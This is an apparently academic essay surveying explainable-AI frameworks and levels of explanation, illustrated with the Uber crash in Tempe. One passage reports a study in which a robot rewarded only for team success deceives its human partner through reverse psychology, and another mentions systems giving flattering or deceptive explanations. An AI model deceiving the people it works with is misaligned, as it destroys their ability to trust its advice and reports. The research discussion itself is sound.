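In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2018) argued that most researchers relied on their own intuition about what makes a good explanation. He thought this could lead to failure, because the experts who understand a model best are poorly placed to judge what a lay user will find helpful. Philosophers, psychologists and cognitive scientists had already studied how people explain things to each other. Miller surveyed more than 250 of their publications and drew four main findings.

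People ask for explanations with a contrast in mind. An applicant who asks why the bank refused her loan may mean "why refuse me instead of accepting me?" or "why refuse me and accept my neighbour?" Miller calls the alternative a foil. Two missed payments may explain the refusal, but they don't explain why the neighbour was accepted if he also missed two. People also expect one or two causes rather than a complete list, and biases influence which ones they select. They find causes more satisfying than statistics. Telling the applicant that "most applicants like you default" leaves her wondering why. Explanation is also social, because explainers adapt it to what they think the other person believes.

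To account for these findings, the formula above would need at least two more inputs, one for the foil and one for what the reader already knows. Miller also cites an argument that people attribute human traits to machines and so expect the kind of explanation they would give for a person's behaviour. The intentionality levels that Dazeley and colleagues proposed in 2021 are based on a similar expectation.

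An explanation that seems natural may mislead. "The operator was watching television" is a short, causal explanation of the Tempe crash, and it contrasts what she did with what she should have been doing. But it omits the software that kept discarding the record of where Elaine Herzberg had been. A company free to select one or two causes would have an obvious reason to blame the operator. Miller's findings are good evidence about what people accept as an explanation, but the accuracy of that explanation needs a separate check. He is also careful not to assume that more explainable systems will earn trust, and calls this idea the field's "running hypothesis".

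### Opaque, interpretable and comprehensible systems

An early attempt at an order came from Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017), in *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?* They counted words such as "explain" in conference proceedings from 2007 to 2016, covering machine learning, language processing, computer vision and cognitive science. Cognitive scientists used the words much more often than the others. Researchers sometimes used them for how a system works and sometimes for how one particular input led to an output. From this, Doran and colleagues derived three notions:

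- An **opaque** system is a black box, whether secret or too complicated to follow.
- An **interpretable** system lets the user see, study and understand the mathematics, as a regression model does with its weights.
- A **comprehensible** system produces symbols along with its output, such as words or pictures, that help the user relate the output to the input.

Interpretable and comprehensible systems both rank above opaque ones, but they improve on them in separate ways, and neither ranks above the other. A comprehensible system can still be opaque inside, and *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) calls such a system a "communicating black box". Doran and colleagues compare the two kinds of system to a doctor's explanations to different listeners, neither of which is better in general. The doctor tells a patient the main test results, and takes a colleague through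 the technical steps from symptoms to diagnosis.

*The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020) considers the distinction unnecessary in practice. It argues that any explanation of a model will be less accurate if nobody can see the model's inner workings, so a measure of fidelity should already reflect the problem. That would be right if researchers could measure fidelity to the inner workings, but they usually measure agreement between outputs. As Rudin pointed out, two models can agree on outputs for different reasons, so the distinction still seems worth keeping.

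Doran and colleagues also thought that neither kind of system really explains anything, because both leave users to put the argument together, and two users may put together different ones. For example, the students who saw LIME highlight the background of a photograph had to conclude for themselves that the classifier was using snow. A "truly explainable" system would combine its symbols with a store of knowledge about the subject and produce the argument itself. Swartout's XPLAIN had done something similar in 1983. Doran and colleagues diagrammed how a modern version might work but did not build one.

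### A checklist from 0 to 4

Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2020), in *A multi-component framework for the analysis and design of explainable artificial intelligence*, proposed a single ladder, on which each level adds one feature to the level below:

| Attribute | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit explanation | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Alternative explanations | | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
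| Knowledge of the explainee | | | | ✓ | ✓ |
| Interaction | | | | | ✓ |

At level 0 the user has to accept or reject the output without further information, as with most neural networks by default. Level 1 systems offer one type of explanation, and Atakishiyev and colleagues place LIME and Grad-CAM here. Level 2 systems add another type, such as a sentence to accompany a heat map, so that someone who doesn't follow one can try the other. At level 3 the system has some model of what the explainee knows, so it can give a therapist the medical detail and a patient a plain version. At level 4 the system explains its output through conversation. Atakishiyev and colleagues base this level on a 1983 BBC interview in which the physicist Richard Feynman, asked why magnets repel each other, replied that a proper answer depended on what the interviewer already knew. In 2020 they knew of no existing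 system at level 3 or 4.

They compare their ladder to the levels of driving automation, which run from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). The comparison is only partly apt, because each explanation level is defined by a different feature, while the driving levels all measure the degree of human control, from which engineers can work out the components each level requires.

Atakishiyev and colleagues seem undecided about whether higher levels are better. They describe the horizontal axis of their diagram as a kind of quality, and their intuition is that some measure could confirm higher explanations as "better". Yet they also warn readers not to infer that a system is better with a dialogue component than without one, or that combining more components will improve its performance. The warning is sensible, since they had no evaluation to show otherwise. So the level numbers show which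 features a system has, but they aren't enough on their own to justify building a level 4 system.

The order of the features is also questionable. In the 1970s MYCIN answered a physician's successive WHY and HOW questions, but it printed the same rule no matter who asked. No column of the table allows this combination of interaction without knowledge of the explainee. The table also has no row for accuracy. Atakishiyev and colleagues say that a factually wrong explanation is obviously inappropriate, but a system could have all four features and still give one.

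### Situation awareness as a scale

Sanneman and Shah (2022) took their levels of explanation from research on situation awareness, which concerns what people need to know. The concept first attracted attention in aviation, as cockpits became more automated and pilots had to keep track of what the aircraft was doing. *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations* expands the pair's 2020 scheme. Level 1 explanations tell the user what the system did or is doing. Level 2 explanations give the reason and relate it to the system's goals. Level 3 explanations tell the user what the system will do next, what it would do in a similar situation, or what would have to change for a different result.

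For example, an engineer might monitor the health of a rover exploring another planet. At level 1 she needs to know the current battery charge, at level 2 the power required to reach the next stop, and at level 3 whether the rover can get there and still carry out its scientific task. A scientist on the same mission needs other facts, such as how the rover classified a rock and whether different light would change the classification.

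This approach lets researchers test the explanations by freezing a simulated mission at random moments and asking the engineer these questions. Her answers are right or wrong, so the test doesn't depend on whether she liked the explanation. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2022) is one of the works that used the levels in experiments.

A person working towards a goal needs all three levels, so the levels don't rank explanations by quality. An accurate forecast is little use to an engineer who doesn't know what the rover is doing now. Sanneman and Shah warn that irrelevant or excessive detail can confuse people and add to their workload. Like Jacovi and Miller, they want explanations to match people's trust to what the system deserves, not simply to increase it.

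Even two frameworks built on the same psychology may place the same explanation at different levels. *Towards an Explanation Space to Align Humans and Explainable-AI Teamwork* (2021) uses the same three layers as Sanneman and Shah. It labels them "What?", "Why?" and "What if?", and puts contrastive explanations in the third. In Sanneman and Shah's scheme, an answer to "why this and not that?" about a single decision can belong to the second.

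### Marr's levels and the questions people ask

Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, used an older set of levels. The neuroscientist David Marr had distinguished the computational, algorithmic and implementational levels at which one can explain a system such as human vision. Zednik attached a question to each, with two at the computational level, and matched them to the people who deal with a system that scores loan applications:

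| Marr's level | Question | Who mainly asks | Example of an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | What does it do? | The clerk who enters the data | It turns these entries into a risk score of 0.794 |
| Computational | Why does it do that? | The officer who decides, the applicant, the regulator | Past applicants with low incomes often failed to repay |
| Algorithmic | How does it do it? | Software developers | It combines several entries into a learned category, roughly "foolhardy" |
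| Implementational | Where does it happen? | Hardware engineers | On this chip |

Zednik uses "why" in an unusual sense, to ask about the pattern in the world that the system has learned. People therefore answer a why-question by looking at the environment rather than inside the machine. For example, a regulator who wants to know whether the system associates foreign birth with risk doesn't need to see the network's weights.

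This helps show what a given method is good for. A heat map always answers "what" in detail, because it shows which parts of the input affected the output. It answers "why" only if people can recognise something in the highlighted parts. Zednik gives the example of a network, probably apocryphal, that learned to tell enemy tanks from friendly ones by the weather in the photographs. A heat map would have highlighted the clouds, which people can recognise. If a network relies on a pattern that has no name, the heat map shows only scattered bright points and doesn't answer "why".

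For "how", Zednik describes work by Hupkes and colleagues on networks that calculate expressions such as $5-((2-3)+7)$ from left to right. A network might finish the inner bracket first, or it might keep a running total and flip the signs as it goes. After it reads the 3, the first method has an intermediate result of

$$2-3=-1$$

and the second has

$$5-2+3=6$$

Hupkes and colleagues trained a second network to extract values from the first network's internal activity, then compared them with the values each method predicts and found that the running-total method fitted better. Investigators must know both methods beforehand to run this test, which may not be possible for a system that works in an unfamiliar way.

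Zednik shows why the "where" question matters with the example of a fatal accident involving a self-driving car, after which investigators may need to find and extract data from hardware that no longer works. They can't answer the other questions until they have that data.

Marr's levels run from abstract to physical, but a more abstract answer does not in itself benefit people more. Zednik thinks existing methods are well suited to answering most questions at these levels. Where a system's patterns are too strange for lay people, he suggests that society might rely on expert witnesses. The public would then trust the expert, and the explanation would serve its purpose without most people understanding it.

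### The explanation scorecard

In *Evaluating machine-generated explanations*, Hoffman, Jalaeian and colleagues (2023) presented a scorecard that grades explanations by how much they help users work out for themselves how a system behaves. The scorecard grew out of discussions with developers in an explainable AI programme run by DARPA, the US military research agency. Early in that programme, five of its eleven systems offered only level 1 explanations.

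| Level | What the user gets | Systems at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Surface features | What the AI looked at | 9 |
| 2. Successes | Examples it got right | 3 |
| 3. Failures | Examples it got wrong | 2 |
| 4. AI reasoning | The rules by which it decides | 6 |
| 5. Diagnosis of failures | Why it got those examples wrong | 0 |
| 6. Exploration | A way to change a case and see what happens | 12 |
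| 7. Interactive adaptation | A way to correct the system, so that both it and its explanations improve | 2 |

Hoffman and colleagues rank failures above successes because failures let users discard wrong theories about the system. Someone who has seen only correct answers may well trust the system too much. A system gets the highest level that any part of its explanation reaches, even if it skips lower levels. One self-driving system gave reasons such as "I see a pedestrian crossing, so I stop", and scored 4. Another diagnosed accidents, which is level 5, but it also let users change the scene and see what would happen, so it scored 6 and level 5 was left empty.

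Three of the scorecard's developers tested it on 34 systems from 33 articles, selected from an initial 165. The first two raters agreed on only about half of the systems, and on 70% after discussion. Agreement reached 100% after a third rater joined and the three revised the definitions of the levels. This shows that a small group can reach consensus through discussion, but not that outsiders would give the same scores, because the raters adjusted the scale to the systems they were scoring. The individual scores put 14 systems at levels 6 and 7, though the article's conclusion reports 11.

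No users took part, so the exercise could not show that higher levels help anyone. Hoffman and colleagues list as open questions whether the levels affect people's trust, satisfaction or understanding of the system. They also found that only 11 of the 165 articles reported experiments with human participants, which they call a major shortcoming of the field.

A more basic problem appears in the score for the sanity-check study by Adebayo and colleagues, one of the 33 articles. Hoffman and colleagues gave its images level 2 because the images showed several maps for photographs that the network had classified correctly. But some of those maps came from methods that had failed the study's tests, and the images also included the output of an edge detector, which uses no model.

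### Two scales applied to the Tempe car

Suppose the Tempe car had produced two explanations after the crash. One is a printed line: "Path prediction failed because each change of classification erased the object's earlier positions." The other is a camera image with a heat map over the bicycle's wheels, captioned "Bicycle: two wheels and a frame."

| Explanation | Level on the checklist of Atakishiyev and colleagues (0 to 4) | Level on the scorecard of Hoffman and colleagues (1 to 7) |
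|---|---|---|
| Printed line | 1 | 5 |
| Heat map with caption | 2 | 1 |

The checklist ranks the heat map higher because the heat map has an alternative explanation in words. The printed line scores much higher on the scorecard because it diagnoses a failure, while the image and caption only show what the software looked at. If the display marked the image as a mistake, it might reach level 3, still below the printed line.

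For an engineer, the scorecard's order is clearly right. The printed line shows what to repair, whereas the heat map suggests a problem with recognising objects, even though the sensors had detected Herzberg in plenty of time. But a warning that the car would not brake for someone crossing there would have been more useful to the operator than either explanation, provided that it made her look up from her phone. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024) adapts Sanneman and Shah's levels to self-driving cars, and such a warning would fall under its level 3, which covers what the car will do if the scene changes in a certain way.

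Both scales would also give the printed line the same level if it were false.

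## The five levels of Dazeley and colleagues, 2021

Dazeley and colleagues sort explanations by which part of the system's reasoning they describe, from its immediate reaction to an input up to its estimate of what people expect of it. The checklist and the scorecard, by contrast, grade an explanation by what the user receives. Dazeley and colleagues place most existing methods at the lowest level. They also connect their levels to trust and social acceptance more directly than the other frameworks do.

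### Levels from the study of animals

Psychology textbooks explain human behaviour at three levels, starting with social and cultural influences and moving down to personal psychology and then biology where necessary. Miller wanted XAI to base its levels on theories of human explanation like this one. Dazeley and colleagues disagree, because AI systems make decisions mainly from data and not through social reasoning. They build their levels from the bottom up, starting with the system's response to its input and adding a level for each further thing that can influence a decision.

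Dazeley and colleagues took their levels from cognitive ethology, the branch of animal behaviour research that deals with animals' minds. A vervet monkey that automatically raises an alarm whenever it perceives danger, such as a snake in the grass, has no motive, and ethologists call this zero-order intentionality. A monkey that acts on a belief that a predator is near, or on a desire for sweet fruit, shows first-order intentionality. A vervet in a zoo shows second-order intentionality if it sees a keeper carrying a bucket and concludes that the keeper intends to feed it. Ethologists disagree about whether such an animal is aware of the keeper's intention or only predicts what the keeper will do next.

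The order counts how many mental states sit inside one another. For a car $c$ and a pedestrian $p$, write $B$ for a belief and $I$ for an intention:

$$\underbrace{B_c(\text{exit ahead})}_{\text{first order}}\qquad \underbrace{B_c\big(I_p(\text{stop})\big)}_{\text{second order}}\qquad \underbrace{B_c\big(B_p(I_c(\text{continue}))\big)}_{\text{third order}}$$

In the third case, the car's software represents the pedestrian as believing that the car intends to continue. A "belief" here is any built-in or learnt "truth" about the environment, such as the remembered position of an object now out of sight. A "desire" is an objective.

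Ethologists have to infer an animal's order from its behaviour, but engineers can inspect their software. Dazeley and colleagues therefore limit purely reactive systems to zero-order explanations. This usefully guards against explanations that attribute wishes to an image classifier. But it also means that they define their levels by how machines work, even though they want the higher ones because of how people think. The levels could therefore be well defined even if the claim about trust were wrong.

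### What a system needs at each level

A **zero-order** or reactive explanation describes "an agent's reaction to immediately perceived inputs". It requires only a system that turns an input into an output. It can cover which objects the system detected, which features mattered most, and whether a different input would have changed the decision. Dazeley and colleagues call this level possibly one of the most valuable, because the others depend on it.

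A **first-order** or disposition explanation adds the internal state that led the system to react as it did. It applies only to systems with goals, beliefs, a memory of past events or adjustable settings that influence their choices. For example, a robot takes the long way round a room because a vase stands in a narrow part of the direct route. A zero-order explanation can report that the robot detected the vase, but the detour makes sense only to someone who knows that the robot also aims to avoid damaging things. A decision tree or an image classifier has no comparable objective, so a first-order explanation would add little.

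A **second-order**, or social, explanation describes how the system's model of someone else affected its decision. For example, a digital assistant might explain that it moved a meeting because it predicted that its user wouldn't want to get up early after watching a late football match. A heat map showing which part of a pedestrian's posture led a car's network to predict that she would cross is a zero-order explanation of that network, because it explains only the prediction. A second-order explanation has to show how the prediction changed what the car did.

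An **Nth-order** or cultural explanation describes how the system changed its behaviour to meet other people's expectations. The system needs a model of what they expect from it. Dazeley and colleagues give the example of two people walking towards each other in a shopping centre. In Australia each steps to the left and expects the other to do the same, but a visitor who does this in the United States may cause a collision. Similarly, a car that always gave way might never get anywhere and would confuse other drivers. N covers the third order and above, including persuasive systems designed to change what a person believes.

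A rule can be cultural without being Nth-order. For example, a programmer can write "keep left" into a robot that has no model of anyone's beliefs. Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz (2021), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI*, count laws and business rules among the expectations an agent may have to meet, but reserve Nth-order (cultural) explanations for agents that actively maintain a model of such expectations. It is unclear whether a stored list of road rules counts as such a model.

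A **meta** or reflective explanation describes how the system produced or selected one of its other explanations, so the system needs access to that process. Dazeley and colleagues draw this level alongside the other four rather than above them, because an explanation at any level can have a meta-explanation. The two kinds merge at the lowest level, where a trace of how a neural network came to classify something as a hat is both a zero-order explanation and a meta-explanation.

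Dazeley and colleagues want meta-explanations as a check on explanations that are simplified, flattering or deceptive. They expect a meta-explanation to be accurate because it interprets the process directly and has no connection to the agent's learning or rewards. This seems too optimistic. Guided backpropagation also works directly from the network and isn't rewarded for pleasing anyone, yet its maps hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network's weights.

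### The Tempe car's possible answers

Dazeley and colleagues list several explanations that the Uber car might have given, while stressing that they are not proposing a cause for the accident. The NTSB's final report makes it possible to compare these with what the software did:

| Level | Answer based on the examples of Dazeley and colleagues | Answer based on the NTSB's findings |
|---|---|---|
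| Zero-order | The system did not recognise a person pushing a bicycle. | The software classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. |
| First-order | It was motivated to stay in the right lane because an exit was approaching. | It delayed braking for one second, a setting meant to prevent extreme manoeuvres after false alarms. |
| Second-order | It believed that the person was giving way. | It predicted at various times that she would stay still or move along the next lane. |
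| Nth-order | It believed that it had right of way and that she would expect it to continue. | The findings support no answer at this level. |
| Meta | It describes how it concluded that she was giving way. | It predicted her path from her earlier positions, which it discarded at each change of classification. |

The real second-order answer is a borderline case, because the software predicted a path rather than an intention. Dazeley and colleagues write that an agent that models only behaviour can't explain why it expected that behaviour. Elsewhere they say that a social explanation should identify how predictions of other road users' behaviour affected a decision, and by that standard the answer would qualify. The ethologists had the same disagreement about the vervet and the keeper.

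A human driver might give answers like the invented ones at the three middle levels. A member of the public would probably find "it believed that she was giving way" easier to follow than a list of changing classifications, but it would have been false. The bottom row contains the facts an engineer most needed. Uber had also made no provision for people crossing outside a crosswalk. This important fact has no obvious row, because a system can't easily report a possibility that its designers left out.

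The answers also depend on each other. If the software never recognised a person, it had no basis for a belief about whether that person was giving way. Dazeley and colleagues allow for this by saying that if someone asks why the car did not give way to a pedestrian it had not detected, the car should go straight to the zero-order explanation.

### Broad-XAI and agents with several goals

Modern systems often combine several algorithms, and a method that explains one of them gives what Dazeley and colleagues call a narrow explanation. They propose Broad-XAI, which combines explanations of the different parts into one coherent account of the system's behaviour. Their design has four components: one that perceives the surroundings, one that represents the system's own motivations, one that models each of the other actors, and one that chooses an action. The explanation levels describe how these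 components influence each other. For example, a first-order explanation covers how the motivations affect the choice of action.

Dazeley and colleagues want the system to pick a level of explanation through conversation. They reject reporting all the levels at once, the simplest way to combine them, because it would overwhelm the listener with causes. They describe a conversational system but do not build one.

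Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz consider reinforcement learning a good foundation for Broad-XAI. A reinforcement learning agent tries actions, receives rewards and gradually learns which actions lead to more reward. They argue that an agent with one fixed goal offers only zero-order explanations, not first-order ones, even though it pursues that goal over time. Its users usually know the goal already, and the agent has no choice of goals to explain.

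This changes when an agent keeps separate scores for several objectives. Suppose a delivery robot rates two routes for speed and safety and combines the ratings with adjustable weights:

$$Q(a)=w_1\,Q_{\text{speed}}(a)+w_2\,Q_{\text{safety}}(a)$$

| Route | Speed | Safety | Total with weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Total with weights 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the car park | 9 | 2 | 7.6 | 5.5 |
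| Along the footpath | 6 | 8 | 6.4 | 7.0 |

With equal weights, the robot takes the footpath, and it can explain that the car park was faster but the footpath was safer. If it had stored only the totals, it could report that 7.0 is more than 5.5, but not what it gave up or why. The robot could explain why safety had become more important only if it also had a record of what changed the weights.

Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz arrange these influences in a causal chain based on Böhm and Pfister's model of how people explain behaviour. For example, someone who barely passed an exam might say that it was difficult, that this upset them, and that they therefore aimed only to pass. In the version for machines, perceptions, events and other people's expectations affect the agent's disposition, which affects its goal, then its action and finally the outcome.

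Most explainable reinforcement learning in 2021 covered only perception, action and outcome, all of which are zero-order. Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz knew of no work on reinforcement learning agents that explained changes in disposition, unexpected events or cultural expectations. They did know of early work that compared an agent's action with what it would have done under other objectives.

Dazeley and colleagues also describe a study by Anderson in which 124 non-experts tried to understand a reinforcement learning agent. Participants who received explanations of both its perception and its behaviour understood it better than those who received one kind or none, but the combination imposed a disproportionate mental load. The result supports combining explanations, but it is not evidence for moving up the levels, because both kinds are zero-order in the five-level scheme.

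### The table of fifteen fields

Dazeley and colleagues survey existing work in a table that assigns 15 research fields to their levels. They suggest six of these as future fields, because the work they cite for them had appeared under more general names. Grouped by subject, the fields look like this:

| Main subject | Existing fields | Suggested future fields |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-order | Transparent AI, interpretable machine learning | |
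| First-order | Explainable agency, goal-driven XAI | Memory-aware XAI |
| First- and second-order | Emotion-aware XAI | |
| Second-order | | Socially-aware XAI |
| Nth-order | | Culturally-aware XAI |
| Any of these four levels | Object-level explanation | |
| Meta | Meta-explanation | |
| Choosing or delivering explanations | Deceptive explanations, personalised explanations | Utility-driven XAI, interactive XAI |
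| Combining levels | | Broad-XAI |

Object-level explanation is a general term for explaining a decision rather than the process behind the explanation. In utility-driven XAI, the quality of an explanation depends on how well the user accepts or understands it.

Rule extraction and saliency maps have no separate row in the table. They belong at the bottom with interpretable machine learning, because Dazeley and colleagues treat rules that imitate a black box, and images showing what influenced it, as zero-order explanations. The 1995 survey of rule extraction by Andrews and colleagues appears in the introduction to the Dazeley paper but not in the table.

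The interpretable machine learning row lists ten works, including the survey by Guidotti and colleagues and the paper on integrated gradients. It also includes the main survey of research on intelligibility, *Trends and Trajectories for Explainable, Accountable and Intelligible Systems* (2018), by Abdul, Vermeulen and colleagues. That survey is about users and sets out a research agenda for human-computer interaction. Its place among methods for interpreting algorithms is odd, because Dazeley and colleagues cite it elsewhere as an example of a human-centred approach. This is probably because the table sorts works by what an explanation refers to and has no column for whether anyone studied the people who received it.

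Some older work might belong at a higher level. When a user asked WHY a second time, MYCIN explained how its question served the goal of identifying the organism, which appears to meet the definition of a first-order explanation. If so, expert systems had reached the second level by 1975, and the field fell back to the lowest level when it later moved to neural networks, which have no explicit goals to report.

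A label that applies to almost every method provides little information. If a label applies to a share $p$ of all methods, learning that a method has it provides $-\log_2 p$ bits. If 90% of methods were zero-order and 2% were Nth-order, the first label would provide about 0.15 bits and the second about 5.6. The levels would not help a hospital choose between a readable risk model, an extracted set of rules and a saliency map, because all three are zero-order. The four problem types of Guidotti and colleagues would be much more informative for this choice.

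The best defence of the framework is that it shows where research is missing, by showing how much of the existing work falls in one part of the table. Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz used it this way in 2021 to list the missing explanations for reinforcement learning. But many of the gaps exist because most systems were classifiers without goals or models of other people, so they had nothing to explain at the higher levels. Whether researchers should fill the other gaps depends on whether higher-level explanations do any good.

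### From human explanation to trust in machines

Dazeley and colleagues base their case for the higher levels on theories of human explanation. People explain one another's behaviour through beliefs, goals and social expectations. If they expect the same from machines, an explanation that leaves these out will not satisfy them, and they will be slower to accept and trust the system. Dazeley and colleagues cite psychology and philosophy to support the claim about how people explain behaviour, but they run no experiment to test the claims about machines. They also cite the view that people accept explanations partly for their usefulness and relevance, not just their correctness. If so, acceptance is weak evidence that an explanation has earned trust.

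Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, tested whether people expect the same from machines. They showed 54 people short animated videos of driving scenes, such as a car turning right and stopping for pedestrians. Participants wrote explanations in response to prompts about why the car acted as it did to reach its goal, how the scene had influenced it, and what changes would have made it act differently. Half the participants read that the car was self-driving, and the others read only that it was a car. Another 382 people then rated 986 of the explanations.

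The self-driving label did not affect how strongly the explanations referred to goals or how good they seemed. Even when the prompt asked only for a description, 38% of responses contained phrases about purpose, such as "waited to". This is good evidence that people readily describe a self-driving car as they would a human driver.

The evidence on trust is weaker. Raters gave higher scores to explanations they perceived as mentioning the car's goals, and this perception was the best predictor of both quality and trust ratings. But the same people made all these ratings, so a good general impression could have raised every score. Comparing the types of prompt is fairer because the experimenters controlled them. Explanations written for the goal prompt scored higher on quality than those about possible changes, but no higher than those about influences in the scene. The goal prompt's advantage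 on trust was less than half as large, and the data were compatible with no advantage.

For the trust question, raters said whether an explanation helped them judge when to trust the car, which is close to what Jacovi and Miller want explanations to do. But the raters never had to act on that judgement. The explanations were also human viewers' guesses about animated cars, so there was no driving software for them to describe accurately or inaccurately.

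### Tests of first-order explanations

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, tested explanations that software derived from an agent's own goals and beliefs. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent stores its goals in a tree whose branches are different ways to achieve them. In one example, an agent that wants coffee can get it from the kitchen, which requires a staff card, from a machine in its colleague Ann's office, or from a shop. It fetches its own card and goes to the kitchen.

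If a user asks why the agent fetched its own card, the program searches the tree and returns six reasons: the agent wanted kitchen coffee, it owned a card, a colleague's card was also available, Ann was out, it preferred its own card to the colleague's, and it preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee. If the user asks why the agent fetched its own card instead of the colleague's, the program keeps only the two reasons relevant to that choice, which are that the agent owned a card and preferred to use it. In Winikoff's tests on 1,000 randomly generated trees, full explanations got longer as cases became more complex, but the typical contrastive explanation stopped growing once the full one had more than about ten reasons.

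He then showed people six scenarios involving a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. One group received full explanations, another contrastive ones and a third none. He analysed 104 responses after excluding people who failed attention checks or answered the trust questions inconsistently. On a five-point trust scale, the median for the robot was 3.5 in the contrastive group and 3.0 in the group with full explanations. For the drone, the medians were 3.67 and 3.17.

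Neither full nor contrastive explanations produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two scenarios, people given full explanations were significantly less confident that the system had done the right thing than people given none. Winikoff suspects that the full explanations were too long or complex. In one scenario, the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula. The contrastive explanation compared this with tossing the pancake and left out the fact that it was ready to flip, and people preferred the full explanation.

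Both kinds of explanation were first-order, so the experiment can't compare first-order with zero-order. It shows that reporting an agent's goals and beliefs is not enough to increase trust, and that length and the choice of comparison matter within a single level. Winikoff regards the systems as trustworthy, and determining whether the contrastive group's extra trust was appropriate would require a test with a faulty robot.

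Zero-order explanations can also influence trust. *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (2023) describes an experiment in which people worked with one of eight versions of a robot that checked locations for threats. Half the versions were always right, and the others had a faulty camera. The robot gave its level of confidence, reported readings from two or three sensors, or gave no explanation. The type of explanation affected trust, compliance and the share of correct decisions. With the faulty robot, people who received better explanations tended to make better decisions. The robot did not explain its goals or its view of the user, so the higher levels don't seem necessary for every kind of trust, at least when the main risk is a broken sensor.

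### Robots that model their users

To give second-order explanations, a robot needs some theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and intentions to others. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) uses theory of mind when a user and an assistive robot disagree about the state of the world. For example, if a user asks for a mug that the robot can't find, an explanation is more helpful if it addresses the user's belief about where the mug is. The paper calls such a mistaken belief "first-order", but a robot that represents it is reasoning at the second order of Dazeley and colleagues.

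*What's on Your Mind, NICO?* (Kerzel, Ambsdorf and colleagues, 2022) presents a framework of explanations that range from non-verbal cues, through spoken accounts of a robot's intentions, knowledge and reasoning, to combinations of speech, text and pictures. These categories describe the form of an explanation more than its depth. For example, a robot could indicate its goal with a gesture or describe a sensor reading in a paragraph.

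*Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction* (Bauer, Gachot and colleagues, 2025) reviewed eight studies of theory of mind in human-robot interaction. In some, people considered robots that reason about human beliefs more helpful or more trustworthy. In another, not all explanations improved understanding or decisions. The review used generous criteria, counting any evaluation by people as a test of whether explanations were believable. Still, no study met its criterion for fidelity, because none examined whether the robot's explanations matched its internal reasoning. People may therefore have trusted these robots more because of explanations that were wrong.

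An accurate second-order explanation could also reduce trust. In *ToP-ToM*, Yu, Serhan and Cangelosi (2023) studied a robot that works with one person against a human opponent. They found that a robot rewarded only for team performance may use reverse psychology on its partner, whose trust collapses on discovering the deception. To prevent this, they had the robot estimate its partner's trust and included that estimate in its reward. The original robot, if it had to explain its advice honestly, might say, "I recommended the left door because I predicted that you would distrust me and choose the right one." This would be a good second-order explanation, and the partner would be right to trust the robot less after hearing it.

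## Explanation as conversation, 2021 to 2026

Dazeley and colleagues expect people to accept an AI's decision through a conversation rather than a single good explanation. The system keeps answering until the explainee has no more questions, a state they call quiescence. They take it to mean that the person has reconciled the system's reasoning with their own view of the world. The conversation determines which of the possible answers, supplied by the levels, the person hears.

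In their account, an explainee compares the causes offered with what they already believe. If nothing conflicts, they accept the explanation. Otherwise they can ask for more, look for a second opinion or reject the explanation as wrong.

### The conversational cycle

The agent goes through the same three steps for every question:

1. It interprets the question. People rarely ask for a particular level of explanation, so the agent needs a model of what this person already understands.
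2. It checks the question for false assumptions. In an example from Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz, someone asks a robot why it didn't catch the ball, which assumes that the robot was aware of a ball. If it wasn't, it should skip the higher levels and tell the person what it perceived.
3. It answers from the highest relevant level that played a part in the decision and that it has not yet explained.

The agent then looks for signs of quiescence. If the person asks for more detail or looks confused, it repeats the steps and answers from a lower level. A question on a new subject starts a new cycle. The conversation can also end without quiescence if the person rejects the explanation or gives up in frustration.

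Starting with the highest level of explanation follows the order in which psychology textbooks explain human behaviour. A high-level answer also implies lower-level information. If a car explains that it expected a pedestrian to let it pass, the listener can infer that the car had noticed her. If the high-level answer is wrong, the listener will probably infer something false from it.

Real conversations include more disagreement than the 2021 cycle allows. In *Towards a Grounded Dialog Model for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2018) analysed 398 explanation dialogues from sources such as journalists' interviews, US Supreme Court transcripts and chatbot conversations. Their model also has loops and follow-up questions, but the explainee can start an argument at any point after an explanation, and the explainer can concede or counter. The 2021 cycle has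 a step for correcting the explainee's mistakes but none for correcting the agent's. A witness who saw Elaine Herzberg crossing the road could reject the agent's claim that she was giving way, but the agent would then explain the same mistake at a lower level.

### A conversation with the Tempe car

Dazeley and colleagues imagine someone asking why the car didn't give way to the pedestrian pushing a bicycle. In their invented version, the car had recognised her, so the question contains no false assumption. The car answers at the top level of explanation that it believed it had right of way and that she would expect it to continue. If the person then asks whether she had shown any sign of giving way, the car moves down a level and describes what it had predicted about her. Asking why the car was in the right lane starts a new branch, and the car can answer that its goal was to take the next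 exit.

The NTSB's findings would lead to a different conversation. The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, so the question does contain a false assumption, and the car should start at the bottom. It would explain that it had classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. If the questioner then asked why it didn't brake for a bicycle, the car would answer that, until the last two seconds, it had expected the object to stay still or move along the next lane. If asked why it predicted so badly, it would explain that it discarded her earlier positions whenever it changed its classification. If asked why it still didn't brake once it had registered an emergency, it would describe the one-second delay that Uber had added.

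The questioner in this conversation finds out most of what went wrong, but only by continuing to ask good questions. Someone else might well stop after the first answer, since "it took her for a bicycle" sounds complete. The car would then detect quiescence before mentioning the discarded positions or the delay. Quiescence is a sign that the questions have stopped, which can happen long before a person knows the important facts.

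### The agent behind the conversation

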